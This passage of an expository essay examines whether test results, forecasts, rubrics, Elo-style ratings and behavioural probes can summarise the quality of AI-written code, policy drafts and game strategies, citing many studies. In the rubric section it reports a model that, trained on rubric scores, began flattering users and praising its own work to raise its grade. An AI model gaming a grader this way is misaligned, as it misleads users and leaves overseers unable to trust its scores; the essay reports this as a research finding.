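An undetected fault does more damage if other code relies on it. Cuadron and Gupta also gave ten agents 280 series of 20 requests, taken from the histories of real projects. Each request had to build on the code the agent had left after the previous one. The agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time, but only 51% of the series.

Code that had passed the hidden tests was a good base for further work. When agents built on it, their success rate on the next request was on average only one point lower than when they built on the human developers' code. Test results are therefore a good summary for this purpose, because once we know them, it hardly matters who wrote the code.

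After an undetected mistake, the next request failed about 18 percentage points more often, partly because the requests that follow a mistake tend to be harder. But the same requests failed 9 to 19 points less often when the agents started from the developers' code instead. Telling the agent that verification had failed and allowing one repair attempt raised the share of completed series from 51% to 59%.

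Wang and colleagues also found that agents passed the first stage of a feature 62.7% of the time, but only 28.5% of the finished features worked as a whole. A quarter of the runs that passed the tests for the final stage failed the tests for the whole feature. Passing the latest tests is therefore weaker evidence that a patch works if nobody has checked the code it builds on.

### Speed, security and maintenance

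Ordinary tests usually don't measure speed. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 attempts by coding agents to make programs faster, and found that only 11% included a performance test or benchmark. They re-ran 30 of the changes that maintainers had merged. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three delivered less, and nine made no significant difference or made performance worse.

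Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program does on inputs that the tests didn't cover. With such a small sample, the true share could be from about 30% to 64%, but even 30% would be a lot for changes that are supposed to affect only speed. The maintainers had accepted all of these changes, which suggests that merge decisions are an imperfect standard for judging test results.

Tests can easily miss security flaws for a similar reason, because these flaws often depend on inputs that no ordinary user would enter. Suppose a patch looks up a customer by inserting the typed name directly into a database query. For a name like "Maria", it gives the same result as a safe version, so both pass tests that use ordinary names. But an attacker who types query code instead of a name may be able to read every customer's record.

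It is less clear whether AI systems introduce such flaws more often than people do. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) cites studies that found frequent vulnerabilities in AI-generated code, and one that found it not demonstrably worse than human code.

Maintainability is hard to measure even after code has been merged. One measure is how long merged lines last before somebody changes them. Rahman and colleagues followed 854,139 lines in 215 projects and repeated the analysis with many methods. Code from agents that worked under a developer's supervision lasted at least as long as human code in nearly all of the analyses.

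The results for Devin, an agent that works more independently, depended on the statistical method. In comparisons across projects, its code changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses when the researchers treated every line as independent, but in only three when they allowed for lines in the same project changing together. How long code survives is also an ambiguous sign of quality, since people rewrite good code when requirements change and may leave bad code alone because they are afraid of breaking it.

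### Making the tests stricter

Cuadron and Gupta's results support the view that tests are still very informative and that better ones leave less room for bad patches. Code that passed their hidden tests was nearly as good to build on as human-written code. It would also help to know how much a given set of tests can miss.

Mutation testing checks how well tests detect faults by deliberately introducing small ones and counting how many the tests catch. Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more. The program contains the condition "total >= 50", and the tests use orders of 20 and 80 euros. Changing ">=" to ">" produces a faulty program that still passes both tests, so the test results can't distinguish it from the correct one. A third test, with an order of exactly 50 euros, would distinguish them.

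Barnes (2026), in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, recommends this especially when a single agent writes both the code and the tests. He notes that software tools can generate the faults automatically and that language models may imitate real mistakes better than older tools do.

A fault that the tests miss isn't always a problem, because some changes to code don't affect what it does. For example, if a loop counts up from 0 in steps of one, stopping when the counter reaches 10 is the same as stopping when it is no longer below 10. Barnes points out that such cases can make the results ambiguous. Someone has to decide which of the undetected changes matter, and by the same reasoning as in Howden's proof, no procedure can do this correctly for every program.

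Mutation testing also can't reveal missing code. If the agent didn't handle refunds, there is no refund code to alter, and the tests may still catch every fault introduced elsewhere.

Ablation works the same way on a larger scale, removing an entire component instead of changing one symbol. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, it would have exposed the unused libraries at once, without anyone reading the code. Running new tests on the unfixed program is similar, with the original fault serving as the mutation. These checks all take little effort to run, and a maintainer could add their results to the summary.

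Written review criteria cover some of what tests miss. FrontierCode limits which files a patch may change and how long the patch may be, and it uses a language model to judge style and design. The people who wrote each task also looked for gaps in the criteria by trying to pass with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution. Lu and colleagues report that the benchmark accepts bad solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro does. But the maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, far longer than it would take to read most patches. That effort makes sense for a benchmark that will test many models, or for criteria that a project can reuse, but not for a single patch.

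### Formal proof

A formal proof can cover every possible input. Someone writes a **specification**, a precise statement of what the program must do. A person or an AI system then writes a proof that the program meets it, and separate software checks each step. Howden's result doesn't prevent this, because the proof only has to work for the program at hand, not for every program.

A proof that a program meets its specification covers only what the specification states. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Requiring the output to contain exactly the same items as the input rules this program out, but still allows one that takes a week to sort a thousand numbers. All programs with a valid proof share the same summary, and how much they can still differ depends on what the specification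 leaves out.

A maintainer with a proof that the code meets its specification can read the specification instead of the code. For a sorting program, this saves a lot of work. A specification for Ma and colleagues' data table would be much longer, since it would have to describe all the behaviour that the 222 tests only sample. It would also have to require that other programs be able to use the library. The agents' instructions included this requirement in plain English, but none of the tests checked it.

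## Can forecasts and scoring criteria stand for a policy draft?

A policy draft rarely comes with a precise specification, and nobody can test a law on everyone it would cover before it takes effect. Analysts instead forecast the draft's main consequences, such as what it will cost and how many people it will help. They have done this for decades with drafts written by people, so there is some evidence on how well these forecasts work.

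### Choosing the attributes

In *Preferences for Multi-Attributed Alternatives*, Raiffa (1969) describes each option by a sequence of numbers, one for its score on each **attribute**. For a draft rule on lorry exhaust, the attributes might be the number of early deaths avoided each year and the cost to hauliers. In a 1976 textbook, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa listed five requirements for a set of attributes:

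- It is complete, covering every consequence that matters to the decision.
- It is operational, so that people can estimate the attributes and use them.
- It is decomposable, so that people can judge a few attributes at a time.
- It is non-redundant, counting no consequence twice.
- It is as small as possible.

Redundant criteria can reverse a decision by counting the same benefit twice. Suppose the lorry rule costs €80 million and its only benefit is better health, worth €50 million. If the analyst lists "cleaner air" and "fewer deaths" separately and values each at €50 million, the rule seems to be worth €20 million more than it costs.

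The more complete a set of criteria is, the larger it tends to be. A complete set leaves little residual spread, but a law can affect almost anything, so analysts always leave something out. *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* (2005) adds that each attribute should be direct, measuring the consequence itself. Tonnes of soot are easier to measure than deaths, but they are an indirect measure, because the same amount of soot does more harm in a city than on an empty motorway.

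A regulatory impact analysis, which US agencies have had to prepare for major rules since 1981, usually converts as many attributes of the draft as possible into money and subtracts costs from benefits. The resulting single number depends on the prices the analyst assigns, so a reader who values a life differently needs the separate attributes to recalculate it.

### How accurate are the forecasts?

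Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared forecasts with later assessments for 25 environmental and workplace-safety rules. The forecast of total cost was too high for 12 rules and too low for 6. This is weak evidence of a general bias, because 18 errors would split at least this unevenly about 24% of the time if errors in both directions were equally likely. However, other surveys mostly suggest that forecasts tend to be too high as well.

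The reasons for the errors matter more for choosing between drafts. Forecasts of total costs were often too high because the rules reduced emissions by less than expected, which suggests that the forecast benefits were also too high. Harrington and colleagues attribute these errors to incomplete compliance and the difficulty of predicting emissions without the rule. Where forecasts of the cost per unit were too high, unexpected innovation seems to have been an important cause.

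Suppose an agency expects a rule to remove 100,000 tonnes of a pollutant, at a cost of €1,000 and a benefit of €1,200 per tonne. The forecast cost is €100 million and the net benefit is €20 million. The actual cost turns out to be €60 million:

| What happened | Cost | Benefit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | €100m | €120m | €20m |
| Only 60,000 tonnes removed | €60m | €72m | €12m |
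| Cost per tonne fell to €600 | €60m | €120m | €60m |

If a rival draft had a reliable net benefit of €15 million, choosing this rule was a mistake in the second row and a very good decision in the third. The error in the cost forecast is the same in both, so an agency can't work out how to correct its choices from a record of cost errors alone.

There are also few cases to learn from. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) drew on studies of 13 significant rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency. Every administration since President Carter's has urged agencies to reassess old rules, but Fraas and colleagues note that these reviews rarely compare costs and benefits again. All the evidence also comes from rules that an agency adopted, so we can learn little from it about the drafts that the agency turned down.

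### Early results as a guide to later ones

If a policy takes years to work, a government can try it on a small scale and use early results as **surrogates** for the final outcome. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that, for a surrogate to be valid, knowing whether the policy applied to a person must not help predict their final outcome once we know their surrogate values. This requirement resembles the no-direct-effect assumption, with early results in place of features of the text.

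Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early results into a single prediction. To estimate how smaller classes affect graduation, for example, a researcher would take these steps:

1. Measure how much smaller classes raise maths and reading scores in a trial.
2. Use older records of other pupils to estimate how graduation varies with the two scores.
3. Multiply each effect from the trial by the matching coefficient from the records, and add the results.

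Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. If each maths point goes with a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each reading point with a rate 1 percentage point higher, the predicted effect on the graduation rate is an increase of 4 percentage points.

The method assumes that the trial compares similar groups, that the scores satisfy Prentice's criterion, and that the link between scores and graduation is the same in the trial as in the older records. Smaller classes might also help pupils get along with others, which can affect their later lives without raising test scores. If that added another 3 points to the graduation rate, the method would miss them.

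Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. A randomised trial in Riverside found that the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. The researchers set aside Riverside's long-term results and tried to predict this figure from its early results, using records from three other places to link early and late outcomes.

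| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 36 | 6.4 | 5.8 |

The effect was large at first and then faded, so after six quarters, assuming it would last gave an estimate nearly double the correct one. The index was close by then because it accounted for how quickly early gains had faded elsewhere. But its estimate after one quarter was far too low, and the researchers could tell that six quarters were enough only because they had the nine-year results.

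Athey and colleagues prove that the three assumptions together have no testable consequences in the data the method uses. If the outcome can take any value, a direct effect could make the true long-term effect anything. If the direct effect is at most *c* for everyone and the other two assumptions hold, the estimate is off by at most *c*, but calculating this limit requires knowing *c*. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of surrogates that have already matched long-term results for similar programmes.

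Surrogates have done fairly well in other settings. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) applied the method to nine long trials in development economics and found that it tended to underestimate positive effects, by 0.05 standard deviations on average.

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined 200 experiments at Netflix. Conclusions from a surrogate index using 14 days of data agreed with those from 63 days of data about 95% of the time. But always predicting "no effect" would have agreed about 79% of the time, because that share of the 63-day results showed no significant effect. The index identified 65% of the changes worth launching and never recommended one that was significantly harmful after 63 days.

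*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from online platforms and universities, who mostly agreed that effects rarely change sign over time. In one exception, Facebook removed some of its quality criteria from the ranking of posts for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. The experts also warned that simple surrogates can perform poorly for new products and radical changes, and many new laws resemble radical changes more than minor adjustments.

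A surrogate also has to come from a trial. A government might trial two or three drafts, but it can't trial 10,000, so somebody has to forecast how the rest would do.

### Paying for honest forecasts

The economist Robin Hanson proposed **decision markets** for this purpose. Experts bet on what will happen under each option, the decision-maker uses the resulting forecasts to choose one, and the market cancels all bets on the options not chosen.

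These cancelled bets can reward dishonesty. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, give an example about hiring that carries over to policy drafts. Suppose the market gives draft A a 60% chance of meeting an employment target and draft B an 80% chance. An expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%, and the ministry will enact whichever draft has the higher forecast. If the expert honestly raises A to 70%, the ministry enacts B and the expert earns nothing. But if the expert also lowers B to 65%, the ministry enacts A and pays the expert for improving A's forecast, while the false forecast for B goes unchecked because B is never enacted.

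Suppose the ministry pays €1,000 times the reduction in squared error. The expert expects to earn (0.1)² × €1,000 = €10 by moving A from 60% to 70% if the ministry enacts A, and to lose (0.15)² × €1,000 = €22.50 by moving B from 80% to 65% if it enacts B. Because bets on the policy that isn't enacted are cancelled, the dishonest expert can expect to earn €10, while the honest one earns nothing.

Chen and colleagues solve this by giving every draft some chance of adoption and dividing each payment by that chance. If the ministry enacts A with probability p, the payment for A averages €10/p when A is enacted, so its expected value is €10 whatever p is. The false forecast for B likewise has an expected cost of €22.50, however unlikely B has become. A forecaster now expects to gain €10 by being honest and to lose €12.50 overall by lying about B.

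No payment rule can make honesty strictly better without the lottery. Suppose the ministry will certainly not enact draft C, and two experts disagree only about C. Any given report then has the same expected payment for both experts, so the payments can't make each one strictly prefer their own honest report. Chen and colleagues credit Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm with an earlier version of this result, for decision-makers who always pick the option with the best forecast.

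The ministry's budget limits how small the probabilities can be. In this example, a forecast can earn at most €1,000 before division by the probability of enacting the draft. If the ministry can pay at most b, giving each draft a probability of at least €1,000/b keeps every payment within budget. Any remaining probability can go to the favourite.

| Drafts | Budget | Minimum chance of each draft | Chance of the favourite |
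|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | €10,000 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | €100,000 | 1% | 91% |
| 10 | €1 million | 0.1% | 99.1% |
| 1 million | €1 billion | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 1 million | €11.1 billion | 1 in 11.1 million | 91% |

With ten drafts and €100,000, the ministry gets honest forecasts and enacts its favourite 91% of the time. If the favourite has an expected utility of 0.8 and the others average 0.4, the lottery lowers expected utility by 0.036. With a million drafts, even €1 billion pays only for a lottery in which the forecasts make no difference.

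These budgets cover the worst case. The average payment is much lower and equals what the experts would have earned in total without the division. If they improve 50 forecasts by €10 each, the ministry pays €500 on average. But in the last row of the table, the ministry must be able to pay about €111 million for a €10 improvement to the forecast for an unlikely draft, in case the lottery selects that draft.

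Chen and colleagues admit that the lottery isn't credible in practice, since a manager would not hire the slower developer. A government would find it even harder to enact a law it believed to be worse. The government could first remove the dangerous drafts, but the market would then provide no evidence about whether those were the right ones to remove.

Another advantage of the lottery is that its fixed rule and random draw prevent the decision itself from carrying information about current conditions, as it can in an ordinary conditional market. In such a market, if a government would enact a spending bill only in a recession, unemployment will usually be high when the bill passes, and the forecast will look bad even if the bill creates jobs.

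The ministry could also ask for a recommendation instead of a forecast for every draft. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, compares the two approaches. If the ministry pays a single adviser in proportion to the utility it eventually obtains, the adviser does best by naming the best draft out of a million, and the ministry needs no lottery. However, the ministry gets no reliable information about the other drafts. The method also fails if the adviser has a larger stake in the decision than in the payment, as a lobbyist might.

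### What the wording does

Even honest forecasts describe only the outcomes someone asked about. Suppose two drafts have the same forecasts for cost and employment. One requires an agency to grant permits to firms that meet a standard, and the other only allows it to. The present officials would give every qualifying firm a permit under either draft, but later officials could use the second to reward friends.

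Small details can also create loopholes. Maine's overtime law exempted work that included "packing for shipment or distribution" of certain foods. Because there was no comma before "or", delivery drivers could argue that the exemption covered packing but not distribution itself. A US appeals court sided with them in 2017, and their employer, a dairy, later settled for $5 million. Adding the comma would hardly have changed a forecast of the law's effect on wages, unless the forecaster had noticed the ambiguity.

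Forecasters who read the drafts closely can allow for problems such as loopholes. If they then forecast equal tax revenue from two drafts, they expect both to raise the same amount after people have used the loopholes. The drafts may still differ in ways that don't affect revenue. For example, one may define "employee" in a way that courts later apply to other laws.

The explanation attached to a rule can matter as much as the rule. US courts can set aside a regulation as arbitrary, and Ascher (2026) writes in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* that judges often check the agency's reasoning closely for errors of fact or logic. Suppose two drafts contain the same rule, which has a utility of 0.8 if it survives in court and 0.3 if it is struck down. If the better explained draft has a 5% chance of being struck down and the other a 30% chance,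 their expected utilities are 0.775 and 0.65. A forecast that assumes the rule stays in force gives both drafts 0.8.

It is easy enough to add a draft's chance of surviving in court as another attribute, but harder to add one for how people with different aims might use a clause in twenty years.

### Scoring drafts with a rubric

A rubric is meant to cover the text itself with a list of criteria, such as whether the draft defines its terms, names the law that authorises it and explains why the agency rejected the alternatives. A language model can apply such a list to thousands of drafts overnight. But for many criteria, it is easier to check that an item is present than to judge its quality. For example, a careless grader will award the point for naming a law even if that law doesn't authorise the draft.

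As with patches, the highest score in a set of drafts tends to overstate that draft's quality. Suppose a rubric has 20 criteria and every draft actually meets 12 of them. If the grader has a 10% chance of misjudging each criterion, independently of the others, the average score is 11.6. The best score among ten drafts is usually 13 or 14. Among 10,000 drafts, the chance that at least one scores 17 or more is 73%.

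A second grader with independent errors would usually give the winner about 12 again, so regrading the finalists makes sense. This doesn't help if both graders make the same mistake, and a model trained to score well can learn to exploit shared mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025) reports that a model trained on rubric scores began opening its answers with compliments to the user and closing them with praise for its own work. The researchers added another rubric to penalise this.

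A ministry could look for gaps in its rubric as FrontierCode did, by asking someone to write a harmful draft that gets full marks. It would need to repeat this for each kind of policy, because a rubric for tax law does not cover aviation safety.

### Governments that draft with AI

In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini. According to Salon's version of the story, *Trump administration plans to write regulations using AI* (2026), the department's general counsel said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and wanted rules ready for White House review within 30 days. "We want good enough," he told colleagues. The department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule.

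A forecast of a rule's effects wouldn't reveal whether a draft explains the agency's reasons properly or includes the text that the law requires. An agency explains its reasons in the rule's preamble, and courts examine them. Yet at a demonstration for US Department of Transportation staff, the presenter described most of what goes into the preambles of the department's rules as "word salad". AutoConnectedCar's *USDOT Plans on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Write Regulations* (2026) adds that the demonstration drafts often lacked legally required text.

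Other agencies use AI more cautiously or for narrower tasks. Several use or test it mainly to handle public comments, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. The US Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts regulatory documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026).

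Agencies do not say which rules they wrote with AI. Bridget Dooling, a law professor, argues in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026) that this leaves people who might challenge such a rule without the information they need. Without labels, nobody can check whether forecasts are less accurate for AI-written rules either. They could be, because the record of past errors comes from rules that people wrote, and the example of sound and unsound patches showed that a summary can be accurate for one source and badly wrong for another.

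### Numbers or judgement?

Defenders of explicit measures point out that unaided judgement also leaves things out. Athey and colleagues observe that researchers with several early results often play down those that are not statistically significant and weigh the rest in a somewhat ad hoc way. A minister who reads ten long drafts will remember only a few points from each, and nobody else can see which ones. When an agency publishes its attributes and weights, a critic can at least point to what is missing.

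Critics reply that whatever is hard to measure tends to be left out, and that a neat table makes this easy to forget. For example, a ministry that judged schools by test scores would give no weight to the social benefits of smaller classes. The critics are right about this, but a minister reading without a table could overlook the same benefits. The defenders' argument is a stronger case for publishing the numbers than for deciding by them alone.

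The platforms in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop use estimated effects as one of several inputs to a launch decision, and managers adjust the estimates when they know that an experiment differs from past ones. The participants generally preferred simple measures to elaborate ones, partly because people stop trusting a measure when nobody can explain why it changed.

Officials could find out whether such adjustments help if they recorded each forecast and their reasons for departing from it, and somebody later checked what happened. Netflix could compare its early and late results across 200 experiments, but governments rarely check the outcome of even a single rule. Harrington and Morgenstern note in *Evaluating Regulatory Impact Analyses* that no well-established criteria exist for judging whether an impact analysis has succeeded.

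## Can a strategy be described by a few numbers?

In game theory, a **strategy** is a rule that gives an action for every situation a player might face. A strategy often has to work against an opponent who wants it to fail, while a draft law, once in effect, mostly does not.

The number of strategies grows very quickly, even in small games. A single round of rock-paper-scissors has three. With two rounds, a player needs an opening move and a reply to each of the nine ways the first round can go. That makes ten choices and 3¹⁰ = 59,049 strategies. With three rounds there are 91 choices and about 2.6 × 10⁴³ strategies. Most of these differ only in situations that the player's own earlier moves rule out, but ignoring those situations still leaves 3¹³, or about 1.6 million, strategies.

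These are **pure** strategies. A **mixed** strategy picks one of them at random, with fixed probabilities.

### The guaranteed payoff

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Rock-paper-scissors fits this description if a win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, because the two scores always add up to 1.

| Strategy | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Guaranteed |
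|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always paper | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Rock half the time, paper and scissors a quarter each | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Each a third of the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the opponent knows the player's probabilities and wants to win, they will choose whichever move gives the player the lowest score, so the last column is the player's expected utility. That one number is then a complete summary, and the residual spread is zero. John von Neumann proved that the highest payoff a player can guarantee equals the lowest payoff the opponent can hold them to. This shared payoff is the **value** of the game, which is 0.5 here.

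A strategy's **exploitability** measures how far it falls short against the worst possible opponent. The third strategy in the table has an exploitability of 0.125. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) calculates exploitability exactly by solving for the best response to each player's strategy.

The guaranteed payoff is a poor summary for a player who expects a weaker opponent. Always playing paper scores 1 against someone who always plays rock, although its guaranteed payoff is 0. If the player knows how often the opponent will make each move, one number is again enough, the strategy's average payoff against that mixture, but this number changes with the mixture. In this game, two numbers are enough for any mixture. A strategy's payoffs against rock, paper and scissors always add up to 1.5, so any two of them determine the third, and all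 three determine the average against any mixture.

### Ratings and cycles

Players of chess and many other games use Elo ratings, which also give each player one number. If two players have ratings r₁ and r₂, the first player's predicted chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((r₂ − r₁)/400)),

so a lead of 200 points means a 76% chance. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, point out that rock, paper and scissors all get the same rating. Elo therefore predicts a 50% chance for every pairing, when in fact paper always beats rock.

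Ratings also depend on who else is playing. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 99% of the time, so all three have the same average result. If we add an exact copy of C, B has the highest average because it now beats two players. Balduzzi and colleagues solve this by weighting the opponents by an equilibrium mixture, which splits C's weight between the two copies and makes everyone's average equal again.

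Cycles also occur in serious games. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a chess model rated 1890 from its games against the chess engine Stockfish, which was set to make deliberate mistakes. Two other models were rated 2001 and 2021 on the same scale, so the first should have scored about 35% and 32% against them. It won both matches, with 57.5% and 56.1%. Beating a weakened Stockfish evidently takes somewhat different skills from beating other models.

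A rating can also hide differences between games. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) combines ten games, including chess, poker and bargaining, into one rating for each of 39 language models. In the first release, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were almost level at 247.0 and 243.3. But Opus did better in every board game except chess, while Sol won at bargaining and beat Opus 118 to 82 at poker. Someone choosing a model to negotiate for them would want to see the bargaining result as well as the overall rating.

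The single rating is still useful for comparing models that are far apart. The top model led the weakest by 346 points, and the overall order changed little when Plomecka and colleagues combined the results in six other ways.

### Counting the numbers needed

To find how many numbers are needed to predict every result correctly, Balduzzi and colleagues use a table of log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance that the row player beats the column player. Elo ratings, which give each player one number, can reproduce the table exactly if and only if, for any three players, the log-odds of A against B, B against C and C against A add up to zero. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where the favourite wins 90% of the time, each of these is about 2.2 and they add up to 6.6, so Elo ratings can't reproduce the table.

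Subtracting the part that ratings explain leaves the cyclic part of the table. Its rank is always an even number, 2k, and each player needs a rating plus 2k further numbers. If k is 1, each player i has a rating rᵢ and two extra numbers, uᵢ and vᵢ, and the predicted log-odds of i beating j are

rᵢ − rⱼ + uᵢvⱼ − vᵢuⱼ.

For the 90% version, we can set all the ratings to zero and place the three moves evenly around a circle, with rock at (1.59, 0), scissors at (−0.80, 1.38) and paper at (−0.80, −1.38). Rock against scissors gives 1.59 × 1.38 − 0 × (−0.80) ≈ 2.2, which corresponds to a 90% chance that rock wins. The other two pairings work the same way.

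Balduzzi and colleagues fitted this model to results from eight Go programs. Three of them, Zen and two versions of AlphaGo, formed a cycle. One version of AlphaGo had a value network, which judges positions, and the other had a policy network, which suggests moves.

| Match | Actual win rate | Elo | With two extra numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version beats policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
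| Policy version beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicts the wrong winner in two of the three matches, and the larger model gets all three right. However, the larger model has three numbers for each of the eight programs, or 24 in total, and there are only 28 pairings to fit, so a close fit doesn't show that it would predict new matches well.

The saving is much greater when there are many strategies and the rank is low. For a million strategies with k = 2, five million numbers would replace about 500 billion pairwise results. But if the results are unrelated, the rank can be nearly as large as the number of strategies, as with the payoff tables for patches.

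### Mixing a few hundred strategies

The best mixed strategy in a large game may give a positive probability to a huge number of pure strategies. Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, prove that a short list is nearly as good. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the opponent has n pure strategies, there is a list of

k ≥ ln(n) / (2ε²)

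pure strategies such that picking from the list at random, with equal chances, guarantees a payoff within ε of the best possible. Ingo Althöfer proved the same result independently.

For n = 1,000,000, the list needs 691 strategies when ε is 0.1 and 69,078 when ε is 0.01. Squaring n only doubles these numbers.

The proof draws a list of k strategies at random from the optimal mixture. Against any one opposing strategy, the list's average payoff falls short of the value by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2kε²). If k is above the bound, this probability is less than 1/n. The expected number of opposing strategies that cause such a shortfall is then less than 1, so some list has none. In general the list can't be much shorter, since *On the Number of Iterations for Dantzig-Wolfe Optimization and Packing-Covering Approximation Algorithms* constructs games where the required number of strategies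 matches a version of this bound up to a constant factor.

The same argument works for any mixed strategy, not just the best one. With ε = 0.1, a list of 726 pure strategies can match a given mixture's payoff to within 0.1 against each of the million opposing strategies. This replaces up to a million probabilities with a few hundred names, but it doesn't compress the pure strategies themselves, each of which is still a complete rule for every situation. It also doesn't help a player find the list or judge a strategy that somebody else proposes.

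By symmetry, there is a list of 691 opposing strategies against which no strategy averages more than 0.1 above the game's value. These can be useless as test opponents for comparing strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, every player, including one who always chooses rock, averages 0.5 against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time.

### Describing a strategy by its actions in test situations

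Another approach is to ask what a strategy would do in a few well-chosen situations. Harb, Schaul and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Evaluation Networks*, applied this to neural networks that control simulated machines. (Researchers in this field call such a strategy a policy.) Their method has three steps:

1. Present a policy with a fixed set of test situations and record its actions.
2. Feed the list of actions to a second network, which predicts the policy's total reward.
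3. Train the second network on many policies with known rewards, adjusting the test situations as well so that the actions become more informative.

In Cart Pole, where the policy has to balance a pole on a moving cart, they used 20 test situations, which gave 40 numbers per policy. They trained the predictor only on policies that scored at most 30 out of 100. They then repeatedly changed new policies to raise the predicted reward, and these policies reached nearly the best possible score.

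Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, found that even fewer situations can be enough. In Swimmer, where a simulated worm has to move forward, they recorded a good policy's actions in three test situations, six numbers in all. They then trained a new network to give the same actions in those situations. It earned a reward of 355, compared with 364 for the original policy. In Hopper, which has a one-legged robot, a network trained on five situations earned 2,200, compared with 2,450 for the original. In Walker, which has a two-legged robot, their method needed at least 50 situations to learn a policy that earned more than 2,000.

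These policies had about 70,000 parameters, so six numbers is a large reduction. The new network still had to choose actions in every other situation, and it chose well because networks like this tend to act similarly in similar situations. Another policy could match all three answers and fail everywhere else, just as a program can pass its tests and fail on other inputs. The description therefore works for the kinds of policy that training usually produces, but not for every possible policy.

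The predictions carry over to some unfamiliar policies. Faccio and colleagues used a predictor trained on neural networks to design a much simpler linear policy for Swimmer, which earned a reward of 345, close to the 360 of the best network in the training data. They also trained a predictor on classifiers of handwritten digits that were right at most 12% of the time, and used it to improve a new classifier to about 65% accuracy. The predictions were fairly accurate for the first 80 steps of improvement and then got worse. This is a familiar problem, because a search for high predictions finds cases where the prediction is too high. Harb and colleagues suggest limiting the number of steps and checking the real reward along the way.

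### Describing how language models act

Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to language models in *Agent Behavior Maps*. They took 500 recorded attempts at household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and calculated how likely each of 100 models would have been to take each recorded action. They could then predict a model's success rate, without running it on any task, from the success rates of models with similar likelihoods. The predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with actual success rates in ALFWorld, compared with 0.63 for predictions based on model size.

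The same description was less useful on MiniWoB++, a set of small web tasks, where the correlation was 0.28 or 0.56 depending on the method, compared with 0.64 for size alone. The description is also long, with one number for each of 10,388 recorded steps. Fujikawa and colleagues note that it can't detect differences in situations that the recorded attempts never reached.

A much shorter description sometimes works. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) uses a model's answers to questions about probabilities to infer a single hidden quantity, which it treats as the model's belief. For highly capable models, this quantity predicted decisions not used to infer it, with a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. This is a favourable case because the decisions should depend on one probability, like those of the maintainer who cares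 only whether the tests pass.

Game-playing programs are harder to condense. In *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026), twelve language models received records of 75 hidden programs playing five games and tried to write code that played the same way. They closed between 34% and 72% of the gap in behaviour between a simple starting program and the hidden one. The models generally did worse with written summaries of the play than with the raw records, although summaries often helped in one game, Halite.

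Models that could read the reconstructed code still won more often against the hidden program than models that knew only the rules, but less often than models that could read the real code. So the reconstructions captured some exploitable weaknesses but missed others. Rahmani and colleagues warn that average similarity can be misleading, because an opponent may steer the game into rare situations where a small difference matters a lot.

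### New opponents

The main objection to these summaries is that all of them except the true worst-case payoff depend on a known set of opponents or situations. Each new opponent adds a column to the payoff table, and its payoffs may not be predictable from the existing columns.

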